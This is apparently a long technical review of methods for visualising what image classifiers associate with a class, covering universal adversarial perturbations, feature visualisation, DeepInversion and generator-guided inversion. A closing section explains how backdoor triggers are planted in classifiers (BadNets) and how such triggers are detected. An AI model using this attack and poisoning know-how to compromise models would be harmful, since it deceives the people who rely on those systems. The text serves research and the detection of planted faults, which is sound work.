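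To test this, they took LeNet, a small network trained on CIFAR-10, and 100 training images. They averaged the second derivatives at the boundary points nearest to these images and found the directions of greatest average curvature. Random mixtures of a few such directions changed the network's answer for nearly 85% of unseen images, and were a fifth as long as noise would need to be. Mixtures of normals did not do as well. The patterns from the 2016 algorithm also lie along strongly curved directions, although that algorithm does not search for curvature.

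Curvature matters when choosing between averaging gradients once and averaging them repeatedly. Along a curved direction, the slope can be close to zero at the original photograph and grow only after the image has moved in that direction. An average over unaltered inputs would then miss the direction, much as it misses an edge detector with a symmetric response. Akhtar and Jalwana's algorithm can find such a direction because it recomputes the gradients on altered inputs. However, the curvature experiments used untargeted perturbations, and curvature may matter less when the search has a target class.

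### Singular vectors of one layer

A pattern can work on most images without having anything to do with a class. Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, ignored the classifier's output and looked for a pattern that disturbs a hidden layer as much as possible. For a small pattern $\varepsilon$, the layer's activations at image $x$ change by about $J(x)\varepsilon$. Here $J(x)$ is the Jacobian, the matrix of slopes of every unit in the layer with respect to every pixel. They maximised

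$$\sum_j \lVert J(x_j)\,\varepsilon \rVert_q^q \quad \text{with} \quad \lVert \varepsilon \rVert_p = L$$

over a batch of images $x_j$. The solution is a singular vector of the stacked Jacobians, in a generalised sense that depends on how one measures length ($p$ and $q$). For one layer of VGG-19 and 64 images, the full matrix would take up about 30 terabytes. Khrulkov and Oseledets avoided storing it by using the power method, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix and its transpose and then rescales the result.

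Patterns made from 64 images changed 60% of VGG-19's predictions on 50,000 images, 52% of VGG-16's and 44% of ResNet-50's. Early layers generally worked better than late ones, and many of the patterns consisted of fine edges. The VGG-19 pattern changed 60% of VGG-16's predictions, more than the 52% changed by VGG-16's own pattern. Khrulkov and Oseledets suggest that all these networks begin by detecting edges, so a pattern full of false edges disrupts any of them. *Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack* (2024) extends the method to patterns that change only a few pixels.

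These patterns show a direction that the network is sensitive to at many inputs. Connecting a direction with castles requires using the castle score or loss, as a targeted perturbation does.

### Which parts of a pattern do the work?

*On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (Park, Wei and colleagues, 2021) compares targeted perturbations made to work across many images with ones made for a single image. The main classifier was a ResNet-18 trained on ten broad classes, such as bird, feline and truck, each combining six ImageNet classes. The researchers made each universal pattern by lowering the mean cross-entropy loss for the target class over a set of photographs while limiting the pattern's length. This is close to Akhtar and Jalwana's method without the refinement. When magnified, the universal patterns contained bird heads, mushrooms and outlines of cars, while the single-image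 perturbations looked like noise.

Park and colleagues cut 64 random patches of 80 by 80 pixels out of each pattern and tested each patch alone. The patches that most often produced the target class also looked most like it. This held after they scaled all patches to the same norm, so greater strength alone does not explain why the best patches worked. They judged the resemblance themselves, without independent raters.

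The unrecognisable parts also mattered. In a second kind of pattern, where the limit applied to each pixel separately, the weakest patches had about the same length as the best ones. Erasing the weak patches or replacing them with copies of the best ones made the pattern less successful. A refinement that keeps only the clear shapes, such as Akhtar and Jalwana's, may therefore remove something the classifier uses.

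A recognisable shape also doesn't prove that the classifier identifies the class the way a person would. When Park and colleagues amplified a bird pattern, ordinary classifiers became more likely to output "bird", but a robust classifier did not respond at any strength they tried, even to the patches that most resembled a bird's head.

### Shifting a pattern

Park and colleagues also shifted the patterns horizontally and vertically, wrapping pixels around to the opposite edge. After a shift of more than eight pixels, single-image perturbations produced the target class 10% of the time, which is the rate expected by chance. Universal patterns became less effective but still worked on many images.

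They explain this by symmetry. Let $x$ be a photograph and $T$ a shift. The shifted photograph $Tx$ is still an ordinary photograph, so adding a universal pattern $\delta$ should make the classifier assign $Tx + \delta$ to the target class. If the classifier gives the same answer when the whole input shifts, it should also assign $x + T^{-1}\delta$ to that class, so the shifted pattern $T^{-1}\delta$ also works on the original photograph.

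The same symmetry limits what a plain average of gradients can show. Suppose shifting the inputs changes neither the probing distribution nor the class score. The gradient at a shifted input is then the shifted gradient, so the average must equal every shifted version of itself. Only a uniform colour has this property, so the class estimate would show no shape. Real classifiers and photographs are less symmetric, because photographers tend to centre their subjects and networks treat the borders of an image differently. But the argument may help explain why Borji and Lin's noise averages showed digits for a network trained on centred digits and nothing recognisable for one trained on photographs.

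Repeated gradient steps can overcome this limit because the first random batch slightly favours some positions, and later steps can build on shapes that have begun to form there.

### What averaging gains and loses

Park and colleagues then repeated an experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, in which a new network is trained on perturbed, relabelled photographs and tested on unaltered ones. The new network reached 74.5% accuracy with single-image perturbations and 23.2% with universal ones, compared with 10% for guessing. On CIFAR-10, the accuracies were 64.3% and 23.3%. Universal perturbations also transferred less well to other networks.

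By varying the number of photographs used to make each perturbation, they could follow the change from one kind to the other.

| Photographs per perturbation | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the new network | 74.5% | 57.1% | 61.3% | 57.4% | 34.3% | 21.8% | 19.1% |

Recognisable shapes became obvious only with about 64 photographs or more, by which point most of the accuracy had gone. When Park and colleagues halved the length of single-image perturbations, the new network did slightly better, at 76.6%, which suggests that accuracy did not fall just because a pattern of limited length was shared among more photographs. Using more similar photographs for each pattern, all from a single narrow class such as one breed of terrier, raised accuracy only to 27.1%.

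Averaging makes the estimate independent of the background. A perturbation for one photograph can exploit features particular to it, such as an edge that needs only slight strengthening to pass for an ear. The gradients for these features differ between photographs and mostly cancel, while those for a cue that works on all the photographs add up. But the classifier also responds to the cues that cancel, and a new network learned far more about the real classes from those cues combined than from the ones that remained. An averaged estimate is therefore easier to recognise but covers less of what the classifier uses.

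The accuracy figures may exaggerate the loss. Universal patterns for one class resemble each other, so a new network can learn to spot a few standard shapes without learning much about real birds. Low accuracy could then be due more to a lack of variety among the patterns than to a lack of information in each one. Park and colleagues found that using more patterns per class raised accuracy only slightly, but this doesn't rule out that explanation if the additional patterns looked like the others.

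### Does limiting the length make pixels cooperate?

Scaling a pattern down to the length limit of 30 multiplies every component by the same number, so it changes only the picture's contrast. For example, a pattern with components 40 and 30 becomes 24 and 18. A pixel that dominated before scaling dominates to the same degree afterwards. This counts against Akhtar and Jalwana's claim that the limit produces "collaborative behavior" among the components, from which meaningful shapes emerge.

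Rescaling can still have an indirect effect over many steps, because it gradually shrinks what earlier steps contributed to the pattern. Suppose a pattern of length 30 receives a step of length 10 at right angles to it. The sum has a length of 31.6, so rescaling shrinks the old pattern to 95% of its former strength. After ten such steps in different directions, 59% of it remains. Rescaling therefore favors changes that recur over accidental ones, but the gradients determine which changes recur. The limit also keeps the altered inputs closer to the originals, which affects where the algorithm takes later gradients.

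The same research group has come closest to testing the claim. In *Label Universal Targeted Attack*, Akhtar, Jalwana and colleagues (2019) introduced a version of their attack with no limit on the pattern's length. In 2021, Akhtar and colleagues ran this version on VGG-16 until the pattern worked on every test image of the source class. Features of the target class still appeared in the patterns. The attack differs from the 2023 method in several ways, including its use of source photographs from a single class, but it shows that coherent shapes can form without the limit. Akhtar and Jalwana do not report running their own 2023 method without the limit.

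Two other parts of the method, clipping and Adam, are more likely to explain why the effect is spread over many pixels. Clipping keeps every pixel of the altered image within the valid range, so no pixel can contribute more than a full change from dark to light, however large its component in the pattern. Adam evens out the components further by dividing each by its typical size.

When neighbouring pixels form an ear or a wheel, the shape must come mainly from the gradients, which inherit structure from the network, because neither operation creates it. A convolutional layer applies the same small filters across the image, so the gradients of neighbouring pixels pass through overlapping copies of the same filters. Khrulkov and Oseledets obtained coherent edges without a target class, and Park and colleagues obtained bird heads without a refinement step. The refinement can make such shapes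 clearer but isn't needed to produce them.

The choice of length measure affects the picture. Park and colleagues found similar shapes whether they limited the overall length or each pixel separately, but the separate limits gave much stronger texture everywhere else. Under a limit on overall length, a larger change in one place leaves less for the others, so the search does better by leaving unhelpful regions blank. With separate limits, filling these regions doesn't reduce the change allowed elsewhere.

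### Are some classes further apart in one direction?

Akhtar and colleagues also used the unlimited attack to explore the regions of input space that a classifier assigns to different classes. They used MobileNet-V2, a compact network, and five transport classes with 965 training photographs each. For every ordered pair of classes, they ran the attack until 95% of the source photographs received the target label, then recorded the length of the pattern. Getting airships labelled as school buses took a pattern of length 3,930, and the reverse took 6,587. These figures varied by about 50 and 165 over three runs, so chance doesn't explain the difference.

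Akhtar and colleagues suggest that the region for airships is like a compact blob, whose images move together towards other classes, while the region for school buses is flat and spread out. But the distance between two regions is the same in both directions, so the attack must have measured something else. If a single boundary lies at 0, with the images of one class between −2 and −1 and those of the other between 1 and 6, moving almost all of the first class across takes about 2 units, and moving almost all of the second takes about 6. This difference arises because some images of the second class lie far from the boundary, and doesn't depend on the boundary's shape.

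Averages over all the pairs fit this explanation.

| Class | Average length as source | Average length as target |
|---|---|---|
| Airship | 3,900 | 5,200 |
| Space shuttle | 4,600 | 5,400 |
| Life boat | 5,300 | 5,200 |
| Steam locomotive | 5,500 | 5,000 |
| School bus | 6,600 | 5,000 |

The length depends mostly on the class that the photographs come from. No class is its own source, so the average for school bus as a target leaves out the photographs that are hardest to move. Fitting separate effects for source and target corrects this small bias. The choice of source then changes the length by up to about 2,900, and the choice of target changes it by up to about 600. The main finding is that photographs of school buses are hard to move out of their class. After the correction, school bus is also slightly harder to reach than the other classes.

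That could be because the region is large, or because the photographs are full of detail that competes with the pattern, whereas many airships appear against an empty sky. The attack also doesn't minimize the pattern's length, and that length includes changes that clipping cancels. One could separate these explanations by measuring the shortest distance from each photograph to the boundary.

Akhtar and colleagues also recorded the most common wrong answers during the attack. These were mainly other means of transport, except when the target was the school bus. The exception fits their idea that the school-bus region borders many others, but they observed it only on the paths the attack took.

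Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues made a similar inference in 2016. They found that untargeted perturbations sent most images to a few dominant labels, and suggested that these labels occupy large regions of input space. A label could also dominate because its boundary is close in the direction of the perturbation, even if its region is small.

### Why do repeated runs give different pictures?

Akhtar and Jalwana don't expect a class to have only one picture, and their repeated runs gave slightly different ones. The algorithm draws random batches, which is enough to send each run towards a different pattern. This can happen only because many patterns work. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues retrained a network on images containing ten of its universal perturbations, a newly computed perturbation still changed 76.2% of the network's answers, down from 93.7%. Their later work gives a geometric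 reason. If almost any mixture of the shared curved directions works, a search can stop at many different ones.

Shifting a pattern gives further solutions. If a pattern with a bird's head on the left works, the symmetry argument implies that one with the head on the right should work nearly as well. The position of a shape in a class estimate is therefore weak evidence about which position the classifier associates with that class.

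How much the pictures differ depends on the measure. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues made five perturbations for GoogLeNet by shuffling the images, found that no two had a cosine similarity above 0.1, and called them diverse. Park and colleagues object that this measure may miss similar content. A striped picture shifted by a quarter of a stripe's period has a similarity of about zero to the original, although both show the same stripes. A similarity of 0.1 is also nearly 40 times the typical value for two unrelated noise images of 224 by 224 pixels. When Park and colleagues made several patterns for the class "feline", the results looked alike. Penalizing similarity inside the network mostly rearranged the same shapes.

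Features that recur in every run are more likely to reflect the classifier than features that appear once. But agreement between runs doesn't show that the pictures are complete. Park and colleagues trained another network to distinguish the six kinds of bird within the broad class, and its patterns included the outline of a chicken and the neck of an ostrich. The original network, trained on the same six kinds under the single label "bird", produced less varied patterns. It may have separate detectors for chickens and ostriches that the search missed because it found a cue common to most birds instead, or it may have no such detectors because its training didn't require telling the two apart.

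## How do feature visualisation and data-free inversion estimate the same features?

To estimate what a classifier associates with a class, one can look for a single pattern that works on many inputs, or build an artificial image from scratch. The first approach comes from research on attacks and the second from research on how networks work, but they solve almost the same problem. Both look for a pattern $d$ that makes

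$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q}\left[\log P_c(x + d)\right] - \lambda R(d)$$

as large as possible. The first term is the mean log-probability of class $c$ over the probing distribution. The second is a penalty on unwanted patterns, such as very bright or very jagged ones, and λ sets its strength.

One gradient step from $d = 0$ gives the averaged loss gradient with its sign reversed. Repeated steps give a targeted universal perturbation. Akhtar and Jalwana's method also takes repeated steps, but it replaces the penalty with a length limit and adds a refinement afterwards. If the probing distribution contains only one blank image, with every pixel at zero, then $x + d$ equals $d$, and the method becomes activation maximisation, the search for a single image that the classifier confidently assigns to the class. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019), a survey, defines activation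 maximisation more generally as finding the image that maximises the activation of any chosen unit.

For the four-pixel classifier, both approaches give the same image up to scale. The dog score minus $\lambda \lVert d \rVert^2$ is largest when $d$ is dog's row of weights divided by $2\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.01$, that is (75, 65, 105, 0), which is 50 times the averaged gradient of (1.5, 1.3, 2.1, 0).

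With a deep network the two methods can give different results, because activation maximisation follows the gradient from one starting point instead of averaging it over many inputs. This helps with symmetric features. The average gradient of $|x_1|$ over symmetric noise is zero, but a search that starts slightly to either side of zero moves further from zero until the penalty stops it. Starting from one point can also make the search miss a feature. Suppose the output is $\text{ReLU}(3x_1) + \text{ReLU}(x_2)$ and the search starts where $x_1$ is negative. The slope in $x_1$ is zero there, so the search never activates the stronger detector, whereas an average over noise would include some inputs at which that detector is active.

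Many of these methods raise the class score instead of the log-probability. Simonyan and colleagues did this so that the search couldn't succeed just by suppressing the other classes. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, also got better pictures from scores, but they suggest the reason may be that the softmax function is hard to optimise through. They add that the problem goes away if an image generator keeps the pictures realistic.

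### From noise to recognisable pictures

*Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009) introduced activation maximisation and used it on the hidden units of networks trained without labels. Four years later, Simonyan and colleagues applied it to the class scores of an ImageNet classifier. Because they had trained the network on images with the mean training image subtracted, their blank starting image represented that mean. They added the mean back to the result, so even this simple method used a little of the training data.

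The basic procedure of feature visualisation is to start with random noise, compute the gradient of the chosen score with respect to every pixel, change the image slightly in that direction, and repeat. Olah and colleagues took 2,560 steps for most of their pictures. Without further restrictions, this produces an image full of fine noise to which the network responds strongly.

Part of the noise comes from the way networks shrink images. If a layer moves a filter three pixels wide two pixels at a time, every second pixel falls under two positions of the filter and the others under only one, so the gradient tends to be stronger there. In two dimensions this produces a checkerboard. Olah and colleagues say they do not fully understand the noise, and they relate it to adversarial examples. Ilyas and colleagues found that patterns people can't see can predict labels, so some of the noise may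 be useful to the classifier on real photographs.

Researchers have three main ways to suppress the noise without using a generator. The first is to penalise total variation, which is the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels. A row of pixels with values 0, 0, 1, 1 has a total variation of 1, while a row with values 0, 1, 0, 1 has a total variation of 3, so the penalty favours smooth images. Limiting the overall size of the pixel values isn't enough, because it treats these two rows the same. But penalising total variation also discourages real edges. Blurring the image after each step has a similar effect.

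Another way is to represent the image as a sum of waves and adjust the strength of each wave instead of each pixel. Olah and colleagues scale the waves so that all frequencies have equal energy, which slows the growth of fine detail. If the scale is inversely proportional to frequency, plain gradient ascent changes a wave of ten times the frequency a hundred times more slowly, because the scale multiplies the gradient and then multiplies the wave again when the waves are turned back into an image. This Fourier parametrisation affects which of many high-scoring images the search reaches first, though it can still represent any image. Olah and colleagues also corrected for correlations between colours, which they measured on the training set, so their pictures aren't strictly data-free either.

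The third way is to shift, rotate or resize the image at random before each step. They shifted it by up to 16 pixels, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and changed its size by up to 5%, then shifted it again by up to 8 pixels. If $T$ is a random transformation of this kind, the search follows

$$\nabla_d\, \mathbb{E}_T\left[S_c(Td)\right] = \mathbb{E}_T\left[T^\top \nabla S_c(Td)\right]$$

When $T$ is a shift, $T^\top$ moves the gradient back into place. Feature visualisation therefore also averages gradients, but over altered copies of one image instead of different backgrounds. The checkerboard is tied to the network's grid, not the image, so it lands in a different place on each copy and mostly averages out, while a shape that works in every position remains.

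A single clear picture of what activates a unit can mislead. One unit's picture contained eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the unit detects the tops of dogs' heads. When Olah and colleagues made several pictures and rewarded differences between them, some had no eyes and one had upward curves. They concluded that the unit mainly detects fur texture, and a search of the dataset found a spoon with similar texture and colour that also activated it. Rewarding variety can also add unrelated details, including eyes.

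### What DeepInversion takes from the training data

Simple penalties rule out images that are too bright or too jagged, but contain little information about what real photographs look like. In *Dreaming to Distill*, Yin, Molchanov and colleagues (2019) found a better source of this information inside the classifier. They wanted to train a new network, the student, to copy an existing one, the teacher, without the teacher's training images.

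Many convolutional networks contain batch-normalisation layers. During training, each of these layers computes the mean and variance of each channel's activations over the current batch of images and uses them to rescale the channel. It also keeps running averages of these means and variances, because after training the network may have to classify one image at a time. The file that a user downloads includes these running averages.

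Yin and colleagues' method, DeepInversion, starts from a batch of noise images and gives each one a target class. It lowers the classification loss plus penalties on length and total variation, as before, and adds a new penalty:

$$R_{\text{feature}} = \sum_l \lVert \mu_l - \mu_l^{\text{train}} \rVert_2 + \sum_l \lVert \sigma_l^2 - (\sigma_l^2)^{\text{train}} \rVert_2$$

Here $\mu_l$ and $\sigma_l^2$ are the means and variances of the channels in layer $l$ over the generated batch, and those labelled "train" are the stored values. A batch of noisy images that drives an edge detector far above its usual level is now penalised, even if the classifier assigns every image the right class.

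The next table shows how much each part contributed on CIFAR-10. The teacher was a ResNet-34 with 95.4% accuracy. Yin and colleagues trained the students only on generated images and tested them on real ones.

| What guided the generated images | Accuracy of the student |
|---|---|
| Classification loss alone | 13.6% |
| Plus length and total variation | 30.0% |
| Plus stored means and variances | 91.4% |
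| Plus a reward for images on which student and teacher disagree | 93.3% |

They also made ImageNet pictures from a ResNet-50 and ran other classifiers on them. For comparison, they used DeepDream, an earlier method, with only the simple penalties.

| Classifier judging the pictures | DeepInversion | DeepDream |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (the source) | 100% | 100% |
| ResNet-18 | 94.4% | 28.0% |
| Inception-v3 | 92.7% | 27.6% |
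| MobileNet-V2 | 90.9% | 13.9% |
| VGG-11 | 80.1% | 6.7% |

The first row shows only that the search succeeded. The other rows are stronger evidence than Akhtar and Jalwana's model-scores, because there were 1,000 possible classes instead of ten. However, all five networks learned from ImageNet, and the stored means and variances also describe ImageNet, so some of the improvement may come from these statistics and not from what ResNet-50 associates with each class.

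Yin and colleagues call their method data-free because it needs no training images, but it does use means and variances that summarise those images. They write that the layers "store the history of previously seen data". A ResNet-50 stores 53,120 of these means and variances. They cover all the classes together, so you can't tell from them what a castle looks like, but they constrain how often edges, textures and colours appear in a batch.

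This makes the backgrounds hard to interpret. DeepInversion generated clouds around balloons and a forest below a volcano. The classifier may use clouds as evidence of a balloon, or the penalty may require some cloud somewhere in the batch, and the balloon pictures may be where it interferes least with classification. Yin and colleagues noticed that many of the pictures had similar colours and plain backgrounds, and suggested that either the classifier or their choice of starting noise might be the cause.

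The generated images also contained less useful information than real ones. A student network trained for 90 epochs (passes through its training images) on 140,000 DeepInversion images reached 68.0% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 72.3% for 127,000 COCO photographs and 76.1% for 215,000 ImageNet photographs. Longer training on blended DeepInversion images raised the student's accuracy to 73.8%, compared with the teacher's 77.3%. For the same length of training, unrelated photographs therefore worked at least as well as inverted images for copying a network.

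### Vision transformers have no stored statistics

Vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and compare the patches with one another, generally have no batch-normalisation layers, and so no stored means and variances. *InvCoSS* (2025), which deals with medical images, gets these statistics by running the entire training set through the finished model. This requires the training data, so someone who has only the weights would need the model's owner to supply the statistics.

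Hu, Wei and colleagues (2024) do not use the summaries in *Sparse Model Inversion*. Their objective is the classification loss plus a smoothness penalty, so it is closer to data-free than DeepInversion. Their contribution is to stop working on patches that seem unimportant. A vision transformer collects the information for its decision in one special vector, and attention weights determine how much each patch contributes to it. At steps 50, 100, 200 and 300, the method discards the 30% of the remaining patches with the lowest attention weights, which leaves about 46 of the original 196.

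This made inversion 2.6 times as fast for a small transformer and 3.8 times as fast for a larger one. Hu and colleagues then used 32 of the pictures to set the number ranges for versions of the models compressed to 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations.

| Pictures used for compression | Small model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 7.8% | 11.1% |
| Whole inverted images | 64.3% | 76.0% |
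| Inverted images with patches discarded | 64.0% | 77.5% |
| (No compression) | 72.1% | 81.9% |

The pictures must produce roughly realistic activations, because otherwise the compressed models would do as badly as they do with noise. That result is useful to an engineer, but it doesn't test whether the pictures show the right features for each class.

Discarding patches can hide some of what the classifier has learned. Hu and colleagues observed that whole-image inversion sometimes produced a garden scene behind a sunflower, or mountains and a lake behind a bird. They call this "hallucination" and want to avoid it, because a student could pick up the same false association. But if the classifier does associate birds with lakes, a class estimate should include the lake. They also report that the patches identified as background barely reduced the classification loss, from 10.78 to 10.69,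 while those identified as foreground reduced it to 0.12, so little was lost for those pictures. However, the method starts choosing patches to discard at step 50, when the image is still mostly noise, and it could easily discard a weak but genuine cue.

### Matching photographs of the class

A more radical way to get clear pictures is to stop maximising the class score. In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) choose real photographs of a class at random, record the network's activations, and adjust an artificial image until its activations have the same distribution. For each channel, they sort both sets of activations and compare them in order. If a channel has values of 0, 0.5 and 0.9 at three positions in the photographs and 0.1, 0.4 and 2.0 in the artificial image, the method mainly lowers the 2.0. The positions don't matter. The method discourages repetition, because an image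 that repeats a dog's eye fifty times would have far too many high values in the channels that respond to eyes.

Görgün and colleagues compared several methods, including MACO, on the same ResNet-50. MACO is a version of the Fourier approach that fixes the strengths of the waves at those of a typical image and adjusts only their phases. They also used CLIP, which matches images with text, to name the class.

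| Method | Correct according to ResNet-50 | Correct according to CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Fourier parametrisation | 21.3% | 6.7% |
| MACO | 29.4% | 12.9% |
| DeepInversion | 100% | 29.9% |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 66.6% |
| Real photographs | not given | 69.1% |

The first two methods produced images that even the network used to optimise them did not classify as the intended class. This can happen when a method raises only one score, since an image that raises the castle score may raise the palace score even more. The figures for DeepInversion may be too low, because the method is sensitive to batch size and Görgün and colleagues used batches of 64 images, while Yin and colleagues used 1,216.

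In a study, 58 participants described the pictures in their own words, and their descriptions were closer to the true class names for VITAL's pictures than for the other methods' pictures. VITAL's pictures are therefore much easier to recognise, as expected of a method that imitates photographs of the class. For one vision transformer, CLIP recognised 68.2% of VITAL's pictures but only 64.8% of the real photographs, which suggests that recognition does not measure how much a picture reveals about the classifier.

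VITAL requires images of every class, so it is not data-free. It drops the log-probability from the common objective and keeps a very detailed penalty. The result shows which activations typical castle photographs cause, whether or not those activations affect the castle score. For units inside the network, Görgün and colleagues reduce this problem by weighting each activation by its estimated contribution to the unit. Still, nothing in the objective makes the picture include a feature that raises the castle score but appears in none of the reference photographs.

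### Letting a generator draw the picture

Image generators provide the strongest priors. The search changes the generator's input instead of the pixels, so every candidate picture looks like something the generator could have learned. Carnemolla and colleagues search for a Stable Diffusion prompt that maximises the log-output for the class. This is the first term of the common objective, with a restriction on $d$ instead of a penalty. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) explains that privacy attacks on classifiers similarly use generators, trained on public data, because plain optimisation gives unrealistic images.

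*ProDG* (Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues, 2026) uses a newer generator, FLUX, to illustrate a classifier's internal channels. It first generates pictures from the names of all the classes and gives each channel the name whose pictures activate it most purely. Purity is the channel's activation at the position where it is strongest, divided by the length of the vector of all channels' activations at that position. The method then adjusts the numerical version of the prompt to increase purity, with a penalty for moving far from the starting name and a reward for variety. It also rotates the channels so that each one responds to a more distinct concept. To explain a prediction, it shows the pictures for the channels that contributed most.

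Participants in a user study identified the right explanation for ImageNet photographs 73% of the time with ProDG, compared with 57% with EPIC and 59% with InfoDisent, which both take their illustrations from real images. When asked which method best reflected the classifier's decisions, they gave ProDG an average rank of 1.85, InfoDisent 1.95 and EPIC 2.20, where lower is better. Borycki and colleagues write that the gap between ProDG and InfoDisent is statistically significant and the gap between ProDG and EPIC is not. This can't be right, because the test applies the same threshold to every gap and the gap with EPIC is more than three times as large. They probably misread their diagram. The questionnaire used only three ImageNet photographs, so the rankings are weak evidence whichever gap is significant.

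They also argue that ProDG is faithful because the classifier's accuracy stays exactly the same. Accuracy is unchanged only because they undo the rotation of the channels before the final layer. A random rotation undone in the same way would also preserve accuracy, so this result doesn't show whether the pictures are faithful.

FLUX learned from a huge collection of images, and the search starts from class names, although ProDG's abstract describes the pictures as coming directly from the frozen classifier's weights, without any external data. If a channel's starting name is "tortoise", the first picture already has a shell, whatever the classifier responds to. Borycki and colleagues list a "generative prior bias" as a limitation. If FLUX cannot draw a concept, the search may not find a valid picture of it, and specialised fields would need their own generators.

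*FeatInv* (Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2025) illustrates how hard it is to separate the generator's contribution from the classifier's. The researchers used ImageNet to train an add-on for a diffusion model that turns a classifier's internal activations for a photograph back into an image. They then measured how often a classifier's first choice for the original photograph was among its top five for the new image. For images made from ResNet-50's activations, the rate was 87% with ResNet-50 itself, 85% with ConvNeXt and 87% with SwinV2. ResNet-50 did better on images made from SwinV2's activations, at 94%, than on images made from its own. The three classifiers may respond to the same features, or the diffusion model may fill in whatever a typical photograph of the object would contain.

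### What a stronger prior costs

Every method in this family combines a classifier with an image prior, and most of the priors come from data.

| Method | What restricts the picture | Images behind the restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Class score with a length penalty | Small pixel values | Mean training image |
| Fourier waves and transformations | Little fine detail | Colour correlations in the training images |
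| Sparse Model Inversion | Smoothness, few patches | None |
| DeepInversion | Stored means and variances | Summaries of all training images |
| VITAL | Activations of real photographs | Photographs of each class |
| ProDG | The range of the generator | Everything FLUX learned from |

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe such combinations mathematically. Maximising $s(x) - \lambda R(x)$ amounts to finding the most probable image under a distribution proportional to $\exp(-\lambda R(x)) \exp(s(x))$. The first factor acts as a prior, even if the researcher chose the penalty only to get rid of noise. They recommend using a model of natural images as the prior $p$ and drawing samples from

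$$q(x) \propto p(x)\, \exp(\beta s(x))$$

where β controls the influence of the classifier.

This formula also covers classification images. If $s$ is $\log P_c$ and β is 1, then $q(x)$ is proportional to $p(x)P_c(x)$, which by Bayes' rule is the distribution of inputs that the classifier assigns to class $c$. If the prior is Gaussian noise, samples from $q$ are the noise images that Borji and Lin sorted into one class, and their average is the classification image. If the prior is natural images, $P_c(x)$ stays the same, but the samples are realistic pictures of what the classifier calls a castle.

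A linear score shows what happens when the prior changes. Let the score be $w \cdot x$ and the prior a Gaussian with mean zero and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The most probable image is the one that maximises

$$w \cdot x - \tfrac{1}{2}\, x^\top \Sigma^{-1} x$$

which is $\Sigma w$, the classifier's weights multiplied by the prior's covariance. Suppose a classifier gives a weight of 1 to a turret shape and 3 to a fine texture, and the prior gives them variances of 1 and 0.01 because such textures are rare in photographs. The picture then contains the turret at strength 1 and the texture at strength 0.03. The turret looks 33 times as important, although the classifier gives three times as much weight to the texture.

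Someone who knows $\Sigma$ could divide it out and recover the weights, but a generator's effect can't be corrected this way, because a generator that can't draw the texture at all leaves no trace of it in the picture.

Zhou and colleagues found that a strong prior helps considerably. They generated pictures for 100 features inside DINOv3, a large vision network, and tuned all methods to reach similar activations. Four people rated how clearly each set of pictures showed a shared concept, from 1 to 4. The average rating was 2.92 for samples guided by a diffusion model, 1.92 for MACO and 1.95 for DiffExplainer, which searches for text prompts. The clearer pictures didn't activate the features less strongly.

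But strong activation doesn't determine what the picture shows. In another test, Zhou and colleagues kept one feature's activation between about 16 and 18 while increasing the influence of a text prompt. The measured match with the text rose from 4 to 41, and the content of the pictures changed greatly. Many different images activate the feature about equally, so which one is produced must depend on something other than the feature.

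In *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers*, Shu (2026) tries to avoid image priors by sending activations backwards through the network, with only a learned scale and offset for each channel. The resulting pictures have much clearer structure than raw gradients. However, the method must start from a photograph, and it learns the scales and offsets by reconstructing training images, so someone who has only the classifier can't use it to produce a class estimate.

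Some natural-image prior is reasonable if the question is how a classifier of photographs handles ordinary pictures, because an unrestricted search finds patterns that may never occur in them. Olah and colleagues wanted to move past such patterns for this reason. The argument is much weaker for someone looking for a planted trigger, which may be an odd pattern that an attacker chose because it is rare. Zhou and colleagues warn that a natural-image prior can miss unnatural evidence that affects the model's output. For example, a photorealistic castle from a generator does little to show that the classifier responds only to castles. A user who suspects a trigger therefore has reason to begin with weak penalties and accept some noise.

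## Do the methods find a feature that is known to be there?

If a method's picture of the class "castle" shows no turrets, either the classifier ignores turrets or the method missed them, and nobody can tell which without knowing what the classifier uses. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a feature. They train a classifier to output "castle" whenever a certain pattern appears, confirm on test images that it does, and then check whether the method's picture for "castle" contains the pattern. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) points out that this resembles finding an unknown fault in practice, except that the right answer is available for comparison. It also warns that planted triggers tend to be unusually strong associations. A method that finds them could still miss a weaker feature that a classifier learned on its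 own.

*Neural Cleanse*, by Wang, Yao and colleagues, describes the usual way of planting a trigger, which Gu and colleagues introduced as BadNets. The attacker chooses a target class and a pattern, such as a white square in one corner, adds the pattern to some of the training images and changes their labels to the target class. Because the pattern predicts the label in the altered images, the classifier learns it during ordinary training, alongside the real features of the class. On MNIST, the classifier assigned over 99% of images with the trigger to the target class and still performed normally on clean images.

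### The Nike sign in the castle pictures

Akhtar and Jalwana tried their input-agnostic maps on three VGG-16 models with visible triggers, including the one in which a Nike sign produces the output "castle". They report that the pictures for the target classes contained recognisable traces of the triggers. This is reasonable to expect from averaging, because a trigger works on any background.

The study shows that the method can find a planted feature, but Akhtar and Jalwana give no detection rate. They also show no castle pictures from a clean VGG-16, so a reader can't judge how often a normal castle picture contains a curve that resembles a Nike sign. They knew each trigger and target class in advance, whereas a user with a suspect model would have to inspect the pictures for all 1,000 classes without knowing what to look for. Akhtar and Jalwana acknowledge that the study doesn't cover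 triggers that people can't see.

Saliency maps of single images are a weak alternative, even for someone who already has an image that contains the trigger. Casper and colleagues tested 16 saliency methods on such images and measured how well each map marked the trigger's position. Most of the methods did little or no better than a simple edge detector.

### Searching for the smallest trigger

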